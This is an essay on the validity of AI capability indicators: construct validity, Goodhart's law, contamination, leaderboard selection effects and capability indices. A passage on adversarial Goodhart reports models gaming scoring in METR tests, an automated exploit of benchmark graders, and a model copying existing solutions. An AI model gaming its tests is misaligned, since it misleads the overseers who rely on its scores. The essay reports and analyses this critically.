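# Can a list of AI capability indicators be trusted when each one measures a narrow proxy?

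## What indicator lists claim, and what it would mean to trust them

An AI capability indicator is a measured quantity that people read as a sign of what an AI system can do. It may be a test score or a figure from real use, such as the share of a company's new code that AI writes. Researchers, journalists and officials usually follow a list of several indicators over time rather than a single one. Nearly every indicator on such a list is a proxy, something people measure in place of what they want to know because it is easier to measure. They want to know about a capability, such as the ability to reason or to do a programmer's job, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety. They call the unobservable quality a construct, and the degree to which a measure captures it construct validity.

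*AI Cartography* (2026), a statistical study of AI tests, uses a typical indicator list, which contains the results of about 4,240 language models on six benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Solve varied puzzles in logic, language and counting | 5,758 | 49.1% |
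| MuSR | Answer questions about long stories, such as who committed a murder | 712 | 42.8% |
| IF-Eval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 531 | 41.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 11,864 | 34.0% |
| GPQA | Answer multiple-choice science questions written by specialists | 1,192 | 30.1% |
| Math Level 5 | Solve hard competition problems in mathematics | 686 | 12.4% |

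A reader can safely infer that the typical model in this sample got few competition problems right. It is harder to tell whether the models knew more of the material in MMLU-Pro than in GPQA. They averaged 34% on MMLU-Pro and 30% on GPQA, but a GPQA question has four options and most MMLU-Pro questions have ten, so blind guessing scores about 25% on GPQA and not much over 10% on MMLU-Pro. The averages also cover thousands of models, many of them small, so they are no guide to how the best systems do. Nor can a reader tell from the table whether a high-scoring model would make a useful research assistant, which is the sort of thing people consult such tables to find out.

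Readers of a table of benchmark scores like this one have to weigh the scores themselves. A capability index uses a formula to weigh each model's scores on many benchmarks and combine them into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. A watch-list, such as the one by the writer Steve Newman, names signs that would suggest AI is nearing some larger ability. It can include both test scores and events in the world, and readers have to decide how many signs are enough.

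### From a score to an ability

In *General capability*, an essay on the units of AI progress, Lewis (2026) separates two inferences that readers of indicator lists usually make at once. The first is from the score to the thing tested, and the second is from the thing tested to the ability that matters.

Suppose one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4. Inferring their skill at this sort of question from their marks is a little uncertain, because luck or a bad night's sleep may have affected either mark. Inferring their mathematical ability from that skill is also uncertain, because the test covers only part of mathematics. If both inferences hold even loosely, the pupil with 6 is still probably the better mathematician. But it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better or, if a third pupil scored 3, to say that the difference in ability between the pupils with 6 and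 4 is twice the difference between those with 4 and 3.

In football, the two steps can fail separately. A stopwatch measures running speed almost perfectly, and someone who needs 20 seconds for 100 metres really is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but running speed is only loosely related to being a good footballer. With ball control, the first step is already uncertain, because a coach can devise a skills test but can't be sure that its points rise evenly with the skill. Comparisons of careers and trophies can show tenfold gaps between players, but Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times harder. In AI, the first step might go from a score on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software, to skill at repairs of that kind, and the second from that skill to software engineering.

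### The vocabulary of validation

Most of the terms for testing these links come from 1950s psychology. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so running the same model on the same benchmark twice can produce different scores.

Coverage is how much of the capability the items in a test or list represent. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss it as content validity, which a tester establishes by defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, uses the example of continuing a sequence. A benchmark with number series such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 but nothing like "Monday, Wednesday, Friday"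 would cover only part of that task.

A criterion is an outcome outside the list against which someone can check an indicator. The tester gives the test, independently obtains the outcome for the same subjects, and computes the correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 when the two measures have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. In Freiesleben's AI example, a firm that picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score should first verify that reasoning scores correlate with skill at tax forms.

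Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validity for situations where, as often happens, no single criterion is good enough. They imagine a test X that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That figure needs no interpretation if X is only used to predict sweating. But it isn't enough to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition. If X also correlates at .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, these results together favor anxiety over ambition, though none of them would be enough alone.

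A measure can come to be trusted more than the criterion first used to justify it. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. They then found that observers agreed more about the mercury than about the feeling, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. Lewis allows that AI measurement might develop the same way, but points out that it has few fixed points comparable to freezing and boiling.

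Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the reasoning about patterns of correlation into a procedure. Convergent evidence is strong agreement between measures of the same capability. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different capabilities, and without it a test may duplicate another test under a new name. Their classic example of failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but correlated at .31, .48 and .47 with the matching parts of a test of general mental alertness, so the scores gave no evidence of a separate social ability. A close counterpart in AI is BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure social bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that its rankings of models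 are closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks.

Campbell and Fiske also give agreement more weight when the methods differ. Agreement between two nearly identical tests shows little beyond reliability. Every test combines content with a method of testing it, so two multiple-choice benchmarks may agree partly because some models are good at multiple choice. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and, say, expert ratings of finished work is much harder to attribute to a shared method.

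### Four claims, four burdens of proof

How much of this evidence a list needs depends on the claim it is used to support. The most modest claim is that model A is better than model B. As long as scores tend to rise with the ability, even unevenly, the higher-scoring model is probably more capable, so decent reliability and some convergent evidence are enough.

A score can show how much better one model is than another only if equal steps in the score stand for equal steps in ability. Lewis tests this on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 719 minutes, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, has one of 293. If minutes were equal steps of ability, this one update would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers up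 to Opus 4.5. Lewis considers this implausible enough to reject the premise. Someone could accept the conclusion on the ground that time is the real measure of a task, but they would also have to accept that a doctoral student is many thousands of times better at mathematics than a child. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests a more modest way to judge how much better a model has become, which is to compare sample outputs side by side.

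To support the claim that model A can do job X, the list needs to cover what the job involves. It also needs a criterion, such as work that clients accepted, and some idea of the score at which acceptable work begins. Comparing models, however finely, is not enough, because a model may lead every table and still not be good enough for the job, or trail in most of them and be adequate.

The claim that progress is speeding up is the hardest to support. A trial period can show whether a model does a job, but not whether this year's improvement was larger than last year's. That comparison requires a scale on which a one-point gain represents the same amount of improvement at every level and in every year, even as testers replace easy benchmarks with harder ones. If the newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, steady improvement can look like acceleration.

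A list can therefore be trusted for ranking models but not for determining when a turning point occurs. The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane built their account of validity on this idea, treating validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Freiesleben objects that their account does little to define a term like "reasoning", and prefers to start, as Cronbach and Meehl did, by specifying how the ability should relate to other abilities. The objection is fair, but validity still depends on use, because even a measure of a well-defined ability can rank models correctly while misstating the distances between them.

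### Symptoms and components

Which checks make sense for a list depends on whether its items are all symptoms of one underlying thing or together make up that thing. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with melancholia and life stress. Melancholia produces low mood, tiredness and bad sleep, so these should rise and fall together, and a questionnaire can drop one of them without changing what it measures. Life stress consists of events such as losing a job, divorce or bereavement. Divorce need not go with bereavement, and a stress questionnaire that left out bereavement would be measuring something else.

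Statisticians call symptom lists reflective and component lists formative, and write them in opposite directions. In a symptom list each item follows from the ability:

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here η is the ability, yᵢ the score on item i, λᵢ the strength with which that item responds to the ability, and εᵢ the error. In a component list the items come first:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

The x's are now the items, the γ's their weights, and ζ whatever belongs to the thing but is missing from the list.

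The Apgar score for newborns is a component list that works. Staff award 0, 1 or 2 points each for skin colour, heart rate, reflex response, muscle tone and breathing, and add them up (MSD Manuals, *Apgar Score*). *Measuring clinical findings* (Fava, Sonino and Guidi, 2025) counts it as the pioneer of a family of medical indexes whose items need not be alike or measure a single dimension. Some of the five signs may well go together, but the score does not depend on that, because it summarises the baby's condition and a weak heartbeat matters whatever the skin colour.

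The direction is sometimes a modelling choice. Opioid withdrawal in newborns causes its symptoms, which suggests a symptom list. But the symptoms vary so much from one infant to the next that Westgate and Gomez-Pomar (2017), in *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development*, recommend treating them as components of severity, with heavier weights for the more serious ones. The standard withdrawal score would look defective if judged as a symptom list, because its items agree poorly.

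Low agreement among items is therefore a warning sign in a symptom list but not in a component list. *The validity of the diabetes self-management questionnaire (DSMQ) in Hungarian patients* gives coverage and agreement with outside criteria as the alternative checks for components. *Assessing the postnatal condition* compared the Apgar signs of 2,093 newborns with an outside criterion, the amount of resuscitation the babies received by five minutes. Four of the signs correlated with it at .44 to .52, while skin colour showed no such relation. This counts against skin colour, but not conclusively, because staff base resuscitation decisions partly on some of the other signs.

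Component lists have their own weakness, because the result depends on how the components are weighted. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* discusses socio-economic status, which researchers build from income, education and occupation. The weights that best predict how long people live may not best predict how happy they are, so two researchers can publish different quantities under the same name. Avila and colleagues warn that adding up items can also hide a gap, because one extreme item has little effect on the total when the others are ordinary.

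A list of AI indicators can be read either way. Someone who takes the six benchmarks above as signs of one general ability should expect models that do well on one to do well on the rest, and a capability index is based on that expectation. Someone who wants to know whether a model could replace an office assistant is thinking of a list of component skills, such as writing letters, keeping a calendar, and finding a clause in a long contract. Models that are good at one of these skills need not be good at the others, but a model that cannot keep a calendar cannot do the job, even if its average score across the skills is high.

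Disagreements about indicator lists are mostly about which of these links will hold. One view is that proxies stop being good measures of the ability behind them, especially once developers aim at the measure itself, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Another is that although each test is narrow, many of them together still reveal the ability they have in common. The third is that only real-world results count, such as work that users accept and pay for.

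## The case against: proxies come apart from the ability

Sceptics about indicator lists argue that a test may be a good sign of an ability in people but a poor sign of it in machines, even if nobody has tried to game it. They also argue that once developers try to raise scores on a test, the scores can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure.

### Tests made for people

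Steve Newman, who wrote the watch-list mentioned earlier, gives chess as an example of a proxy that failed before anyone made it a target. In the early days of computing, people wanted to know whether a machine could think. Thinking is hard to measure, so they asked when a machine would play chess well, because chess seemed to require thinking. Programs then became very good at chess by searching through huge numbers of moves, without gaining any general ability to reason. The bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they practise, is a similar case. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it in 2023, helped by a vast amount of training text, but it lacked other things a lawyer needs, such as a memory of past conversations and the habit of sticking to known facts.

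People came to trust both tests by using them on humans, whose abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can pass the bar exam can almost always remember what a client said last week, so examiners have no reason to test for it. An exam can safely leave out abilities that every human candidate has, but only if all the candidates are human. The correlation between exam scores and job performance depends on the population, so someone has to measure it again when the population changes.

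Newman also thinks that the features that make a proxy convenient make it risky. A chessboard or an exam booklet contains everything relevant to the task, which makes answers easy to mark but also rewards methods that work only in such tidy conditions. Newman judges that past forecasts were mostly too pessimistic about when AI would master games and other artificial tasks, and too optimistic about self-driving cars. One real-world task is weak evidence for a general rule, but these are the errors we would expect if the proxies were easier than the abilities they stood for.

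Real-world events can also be misleading indicators. The indicator "AI publishes a book" would have been met in 1984, when a program called Racter produced a volume of odd stories and poems that interested people mainly because a computer had written them. Sceptics make related complaints about counts of AI-written code and about needle tests, in which a model must find one fact hidden in a long text.

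Adding indicators to a list does not make it more trustworthy if they all miss the same abilities. Newman imagines a robot that matches human champions at skiing, then at tennis, gymnastics and swimming. None of these is a team sport or a contact sport, so the growing count doesn't show that the robot will soon master the rest.

### Can any test be general?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can cover everything in "general" vision or language understanding, because every dataset is finite and reflects the circumstances in which somebody put it together. They compare such benchmarks to the museum Grover visits in the Sesame Street storybook that inspired the paper's title. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

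They examine two famous benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of computer vision. Its makers took the categories from a database of English words that linguists had built for other purposes. About 45% of the images in one version came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. GLUE is a set of English-language tasks that became a standard test of language understanding. Its makers asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They removed those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement, and ended up with eight or nine tasks. About half of these were of one type, drawing inferences from sentences. When a model beat the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in 2021, Microsoft nevertheless called it an important milestone toward general AI.

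The argument that a finite test cannot measure a general ability is weak by itself, because it would rule out every test. A driving test covers only a few streets, but it still gives some evidence of how a person drives elsewhere. The more damaging criticism is that GLUE lacks content validity, because its makers did not define the full set of tasks it should represent or sample from that set systematically. Raji and colleagues think that adding more tasks would not help. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors. That seems right as long as nobody can say what the full range of "general" tasks includes.

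Unclear definitions are common beyond these two cases. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or no definition, and slightly less than half came without any argument or evidence that they measured it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) covers about 110 publications critical of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Because it selected works that set out to criticise benchmarks, the collection shows which kinds of fault critics have found, not how many benchmarks have them.

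### Goodhart's law

All of this can happen when nobody is trying to raise a score, and trying to raise one can make it a worse measure. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 discussion of auditing in British universities.

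*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four processes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but they damage an indicator in different ways and call for different remedies.

### Regressional: choosing the lucky

Selecting for a high score also selects for anything besides ability that raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player.

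The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let a model's score P be the sum of its capability C and an error E:

P = C + E

Measure all three from their averages, and suppose that C and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Half the variation in scores then comes from capability, and the best estimate of a model's capability is half its score:

expected C = P × Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(E)) = P / 2

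A developer who picks a model because it has a score of P = 3 should therefore expect a capability of C = 1.5. Suppose some developers then start tuning their models to the test and others don't. Scores vary more for reasons unrelated to capability, and the variance of the error rises to 4. The expected capability for a score of 3 is now 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, and a model would need a score of 7.5 to have an expected capability of 1.5.

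Error in the proxies also makes rankings less reliable, though it affects them less than it affects estimates of capability. If two models score 3 and 2 and the error variance is 1, the probability that the higher scorer is more capable is about 69%. If the variance is 4, the probability falls to about 56%.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a reader who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for the noise by shrinking them. But the noise changes when developers target the scores. A reader who learned to halve the scores before the tuning began, and kept halving them, would now overestimate the chosen model's capability by a factor of two and a half.

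Normal distributions also make this a mild case, because a higher score always implies a higher expected capability. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum with errors that are occasionally enormous. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of capability, then among the highest scorers, a higher score tends to mean lower capability. A leaked answer key might produce such errors, because it can raise one model's score far above the rest.

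Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows how selection works in practice. Visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

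Picking the best of several ratings inflates the winner's rating even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069. A 17-point gap means that the higher-rated model is expected to win about 52% of the votes against the other, and it is within the margin of error of roughly 20 points on each rating. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places by luck. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

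Real variants differ, so choosing the best one can raise a score more. Two versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they give two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Selection certainly raises scores, but we don't know by how much. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has an interest in the outcome because it enters its own models in the Arena.

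### Extremal: where the relation breaks

A proxy may follow the goal closely over the usual range but stop following it at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind is stronger than the instrument can withstand. Above that speed, the readings no longer have the same relation to storm damage.

Something similar happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from SWE-bench. Each task describes a fault in a real program, and hidden tests check whether the model has repaired it. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when announcing new models. OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the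 models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of these tasks, the tests or the description had serious flaws. For instance, some tests required a function name that the description didn't mention, and others checked for features that it didn't specify.

That comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. When the best models scored 40%, a higher score was a good sign of better programming, but near 80%, much of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks that better programming could not solve. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the entire gain over the previous six months.

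OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and the company retracted its recommendation. If that estimate is right, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete repair, and others can be passed only by meeting an unstated requirement.

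Benchmarks also become less useful at the top of the scale because of saturation, when the leading models score so similarly that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure it with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ is the best score on a benchmark, s₅ the fifth best, and SE the standard error of the difference between them. If that difference is small compared with SE, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated, with older benchmarks saturated more often. Benchmarks compiled by experts stayed unsaturated longer. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison was unlikely to detect one.

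The count of 29 also depends on an assumption about noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark with n items as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 80% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth best scores 77%. Their rule gives a saturation index of 0.94, which they class as very high. Counting all 500 items gives 0.26, which they class as low. When they used the full count on their own data, more than four in five benchmarks moved to a different band, although the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same. The claim that older benchmarks are worse at separating the leading models is therefore safer than the claim that half of all benchmarks have stopped separating them. Akhtar and colleagues also note that if a benchmark was valid, saturation means that models have learned to do the task, so saturation doesn't imply that anyone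 gamed the test.

### Causal: a higher score by another route

Contamination partly explains GPT-5.2's success on the near-impossible tasks. Testers use this term when material from a test, or about its answers, gets into a model's training data. In one of the tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter, so it had evidently learned about the change in training.

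To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solutions and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns per task. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem, and in one case Gemini did so from little more than the task's identification number. This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the answers, but it does not show how many points they gained as a result.

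Contamination is an example of the causal mechanism, in which someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' marks without improving their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example, in which people judge the quality of answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words. A system that learns to write at length will then raise its score without becoming more informative.

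Familiarity with the style of a test can have a similar effect even without leaked answers. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena conversations. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena training did not improve their MMLU results.

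Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. But MMLU is a poor check, since practice in conversation could make a model better at conversation without teaching it any chemistry. A test of conversation from outside the Arena would have been more informative. The experiment does show that Arena data helps providers get high ratings, and their access to it was very unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download received less than 30% in total. Old data also helps with new tests, because some requests recur. Of the requests that Singh and colleagues saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

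### Adversarial: other people's goals

A company that publishes benchmark scores wants to sell its models, but readers want to know how good the models are. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this kind of conflict with a story, possibly a legend, from colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

Branford and Kraft discuss two cases of suspected gaming in AI. In the first, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the "results were fudged a little bit". The second concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. Neither organisation disclosed the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model's high score, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was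 only verbal. Branford and Kraft say that such conduct invalidates the very idea of evaluation. That is too strong for FrontierMath. Readers had good reason to distrust the score, but OpenAI may have kept its promise, and nobody has shown that the score was wrong.

A model can also deliberately manipulate the measure used to test it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this possibility out of its experiments because its models were not capable enough, but later models are. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by METR in which o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of runs. This can happen without any developer intending it, because training rewards a model for high scores and gaming the scoring is sometimes easier than doing the task.

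Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built an automated system that searches for weaknesses in a benchmark's scoring and tries to exploit them. They ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks, which test models on computer work such as repairing software or using websites. The system found 219 separate flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a checklist audit of ten agent benchmarks, seven of which contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. Shortcuts raise scores and impossible tasks lower them, so it may be unclear whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low overall.

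An audit of this kind shows what score is possible by cheating, and most published scores may still be legitimate. But Wang and colleagues mention at least one that was partly unearned. The model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it had copied an existing solution in about a quarter of its successes. Readers cannot detect such copying from the percentage alone. However, the flaws can often be repaired. After repeated rounds of attack and repair on four of the better-designed benchmarks, fewer than 10% of tasks remained exploitable, and two benchmarks had none left after three rounds.

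### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The recent history of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, illustrates several of these problems. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The foundation's own *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that at launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, a result the foundation verified.

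Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard setup, so nearly 30 points depended on the setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A table that listed 100% for Astra and 79% for Fable would rank Astra first, even though Fable did better under equal conditions. Both of Astra's scores are correct, and someone who can use the adapted setup may care most about the higher one, but only the lower one is comparable with Fable's.

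Targeting probably accounts for part of the rise, since the ARC tests are famous and developers have every reason to prepare for them. The foundation's test design also makes rapid gains more likely, because it looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models. In terms of P = C + E, this favours tasks on which current models score unusually badly for their general level. Later models' scores on those tasks would be likely to rise towards their general level even if their capability had grown only modestly.

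Still, the models clearly improved. Scores on the standard setup rose from under 1% to between 70% and 79%, and scores on the previous test in the series also rose sharply. *ARC-AGI-2*, a May 2025 paper by François Chollet and colleagues, reported that o3 had scored 3% on that earlier test, and Astra now scores 95.8%. Current models can solve kinds of puzzle that models could not solve a year or so ago. These scores don't show whether the models' ability to learn unfamiliar things outside such puzzles has grown nearly as much. Measuring that would require tasks that neither ARC's designers nor the models' developers had chosen.

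### What targeting leaves intact

Defenders of benchmarks reply that aiming at a test is often a good way to acquire the skill. A student who practises for a piano exam learns to play the piano. Raji and colleagues themselves accept that the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would not have been possible without ImageNet, and that the influential language model BERT first proved itself on GLUE. In both cases, researchers pursued a narrow score and produced methods that worked far beyond it. SWE-bench Verified was also useful for a time, and OpenAI still considers the early results on it a strong signal of progress. To check whether practice has built a skill or only raised a score, testers can give the model tasks of the same kind that its developers did not prepare for.

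When researchers do write fresh questions to match an old benchmark, scores often fall but the models tend to keep roughly the same order, a regularity on which the computer scientist Moritz Hardt builds a defence of rankings. A small change to the earlier equation shows how this can happen:

P = C + b + E

Here b is the amount by which targeting inflates a score. If b is the same for every model, it doesn't affect their ranking, so someone who wants to know which of two models is better can ignore it. But it matters to someone deciding whether a model is good enough for a job, because the score that indicates acceptable work has risen by an unknown amount.

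The defence of rankings therefore depends on developers optimising for a test to roughly the same degree. They did not on Chatbot Arena, where Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing private versions in the months when Meta was testing its 27.

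## The case for: many narrow tests together reveal general ability

Defenders of indicator lists accept that each test is narrow, but they point out that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. If a general ability explains this pattern, combining many narrow scores should measure it better than any single score does, because the peculiarities of the individual tests will partly cancel out.

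### Scores that rise together

The study of human intelligence began with the similar observation that people with better verbal skills also tend to have better memories and spatial skills. The average correlation between tests of these abilities is about .45 to .50. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the agreement among many test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for one in AI.

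Ilić and Gignac started with public results for 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of these were near-copies, so they kept only 591 that differed clearly in name or size. The twelve tests covered areas such as common sense, school arithmetic and academic subjects. Scores on them correlated at .73 on average, well above the human figure. Two larger samples that included more of the near-copies gave very similar results.

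With correlations this high, pooling works very well. Suppose that 73% of the variance in each score comes from something all twelve tests share and 27% from something peculiar to the test. Averaging the twelve scores leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the peculiar part by twelve:

shared part of the average = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27/12) ≈ 0.97

The average therefore measures almost only what the tests have in common. That may be general ability, but it also includes anything else that raises all the scores at once, such as practice at multiple-choice questions. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor is intelligence or achievement. A student who has memorised the whole syllabus will do well in every exam but still struggle with a problem outside it.

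They also found that models with more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, scored higher on the general factor. So some of the agreement between tests must come from mixing very small and very large models in one sample. The tests probably agree less about the few leading models that readers usually want to compare.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reached a similar result using principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of the scores that preserve most of their variation. Three sums preserved about 97% of it. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which they call general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. Because the three sums together account for the 97%, it doesn't show that one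 number is enough. But within a family of similar models, the sums rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, which is measured independently of any test.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Comparing models by their average scores is only fair if they have all been run on the same tests, which is rarely the case. The oldest models were never run on the newest benchmarks, and there is little reason to run new models on old benchmarks where they would all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by borrowing from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those ranked, paid for the work and employs two of the paper's five authors.

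The index assumes that model m's score on benchmark b follows one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of the model, D_b the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b the benchmark's slope, which is explained below. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, x is 0 and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score above that and a less capable one below.

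Suppose that two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Solving the formula for the difference between capability and difficulty gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

which is about 2 for the first model and about −1 for the second. One model is two units above the benchmark and the other is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. This holds whatever the difficulty of the benchmark, because the difficulty cancels out.

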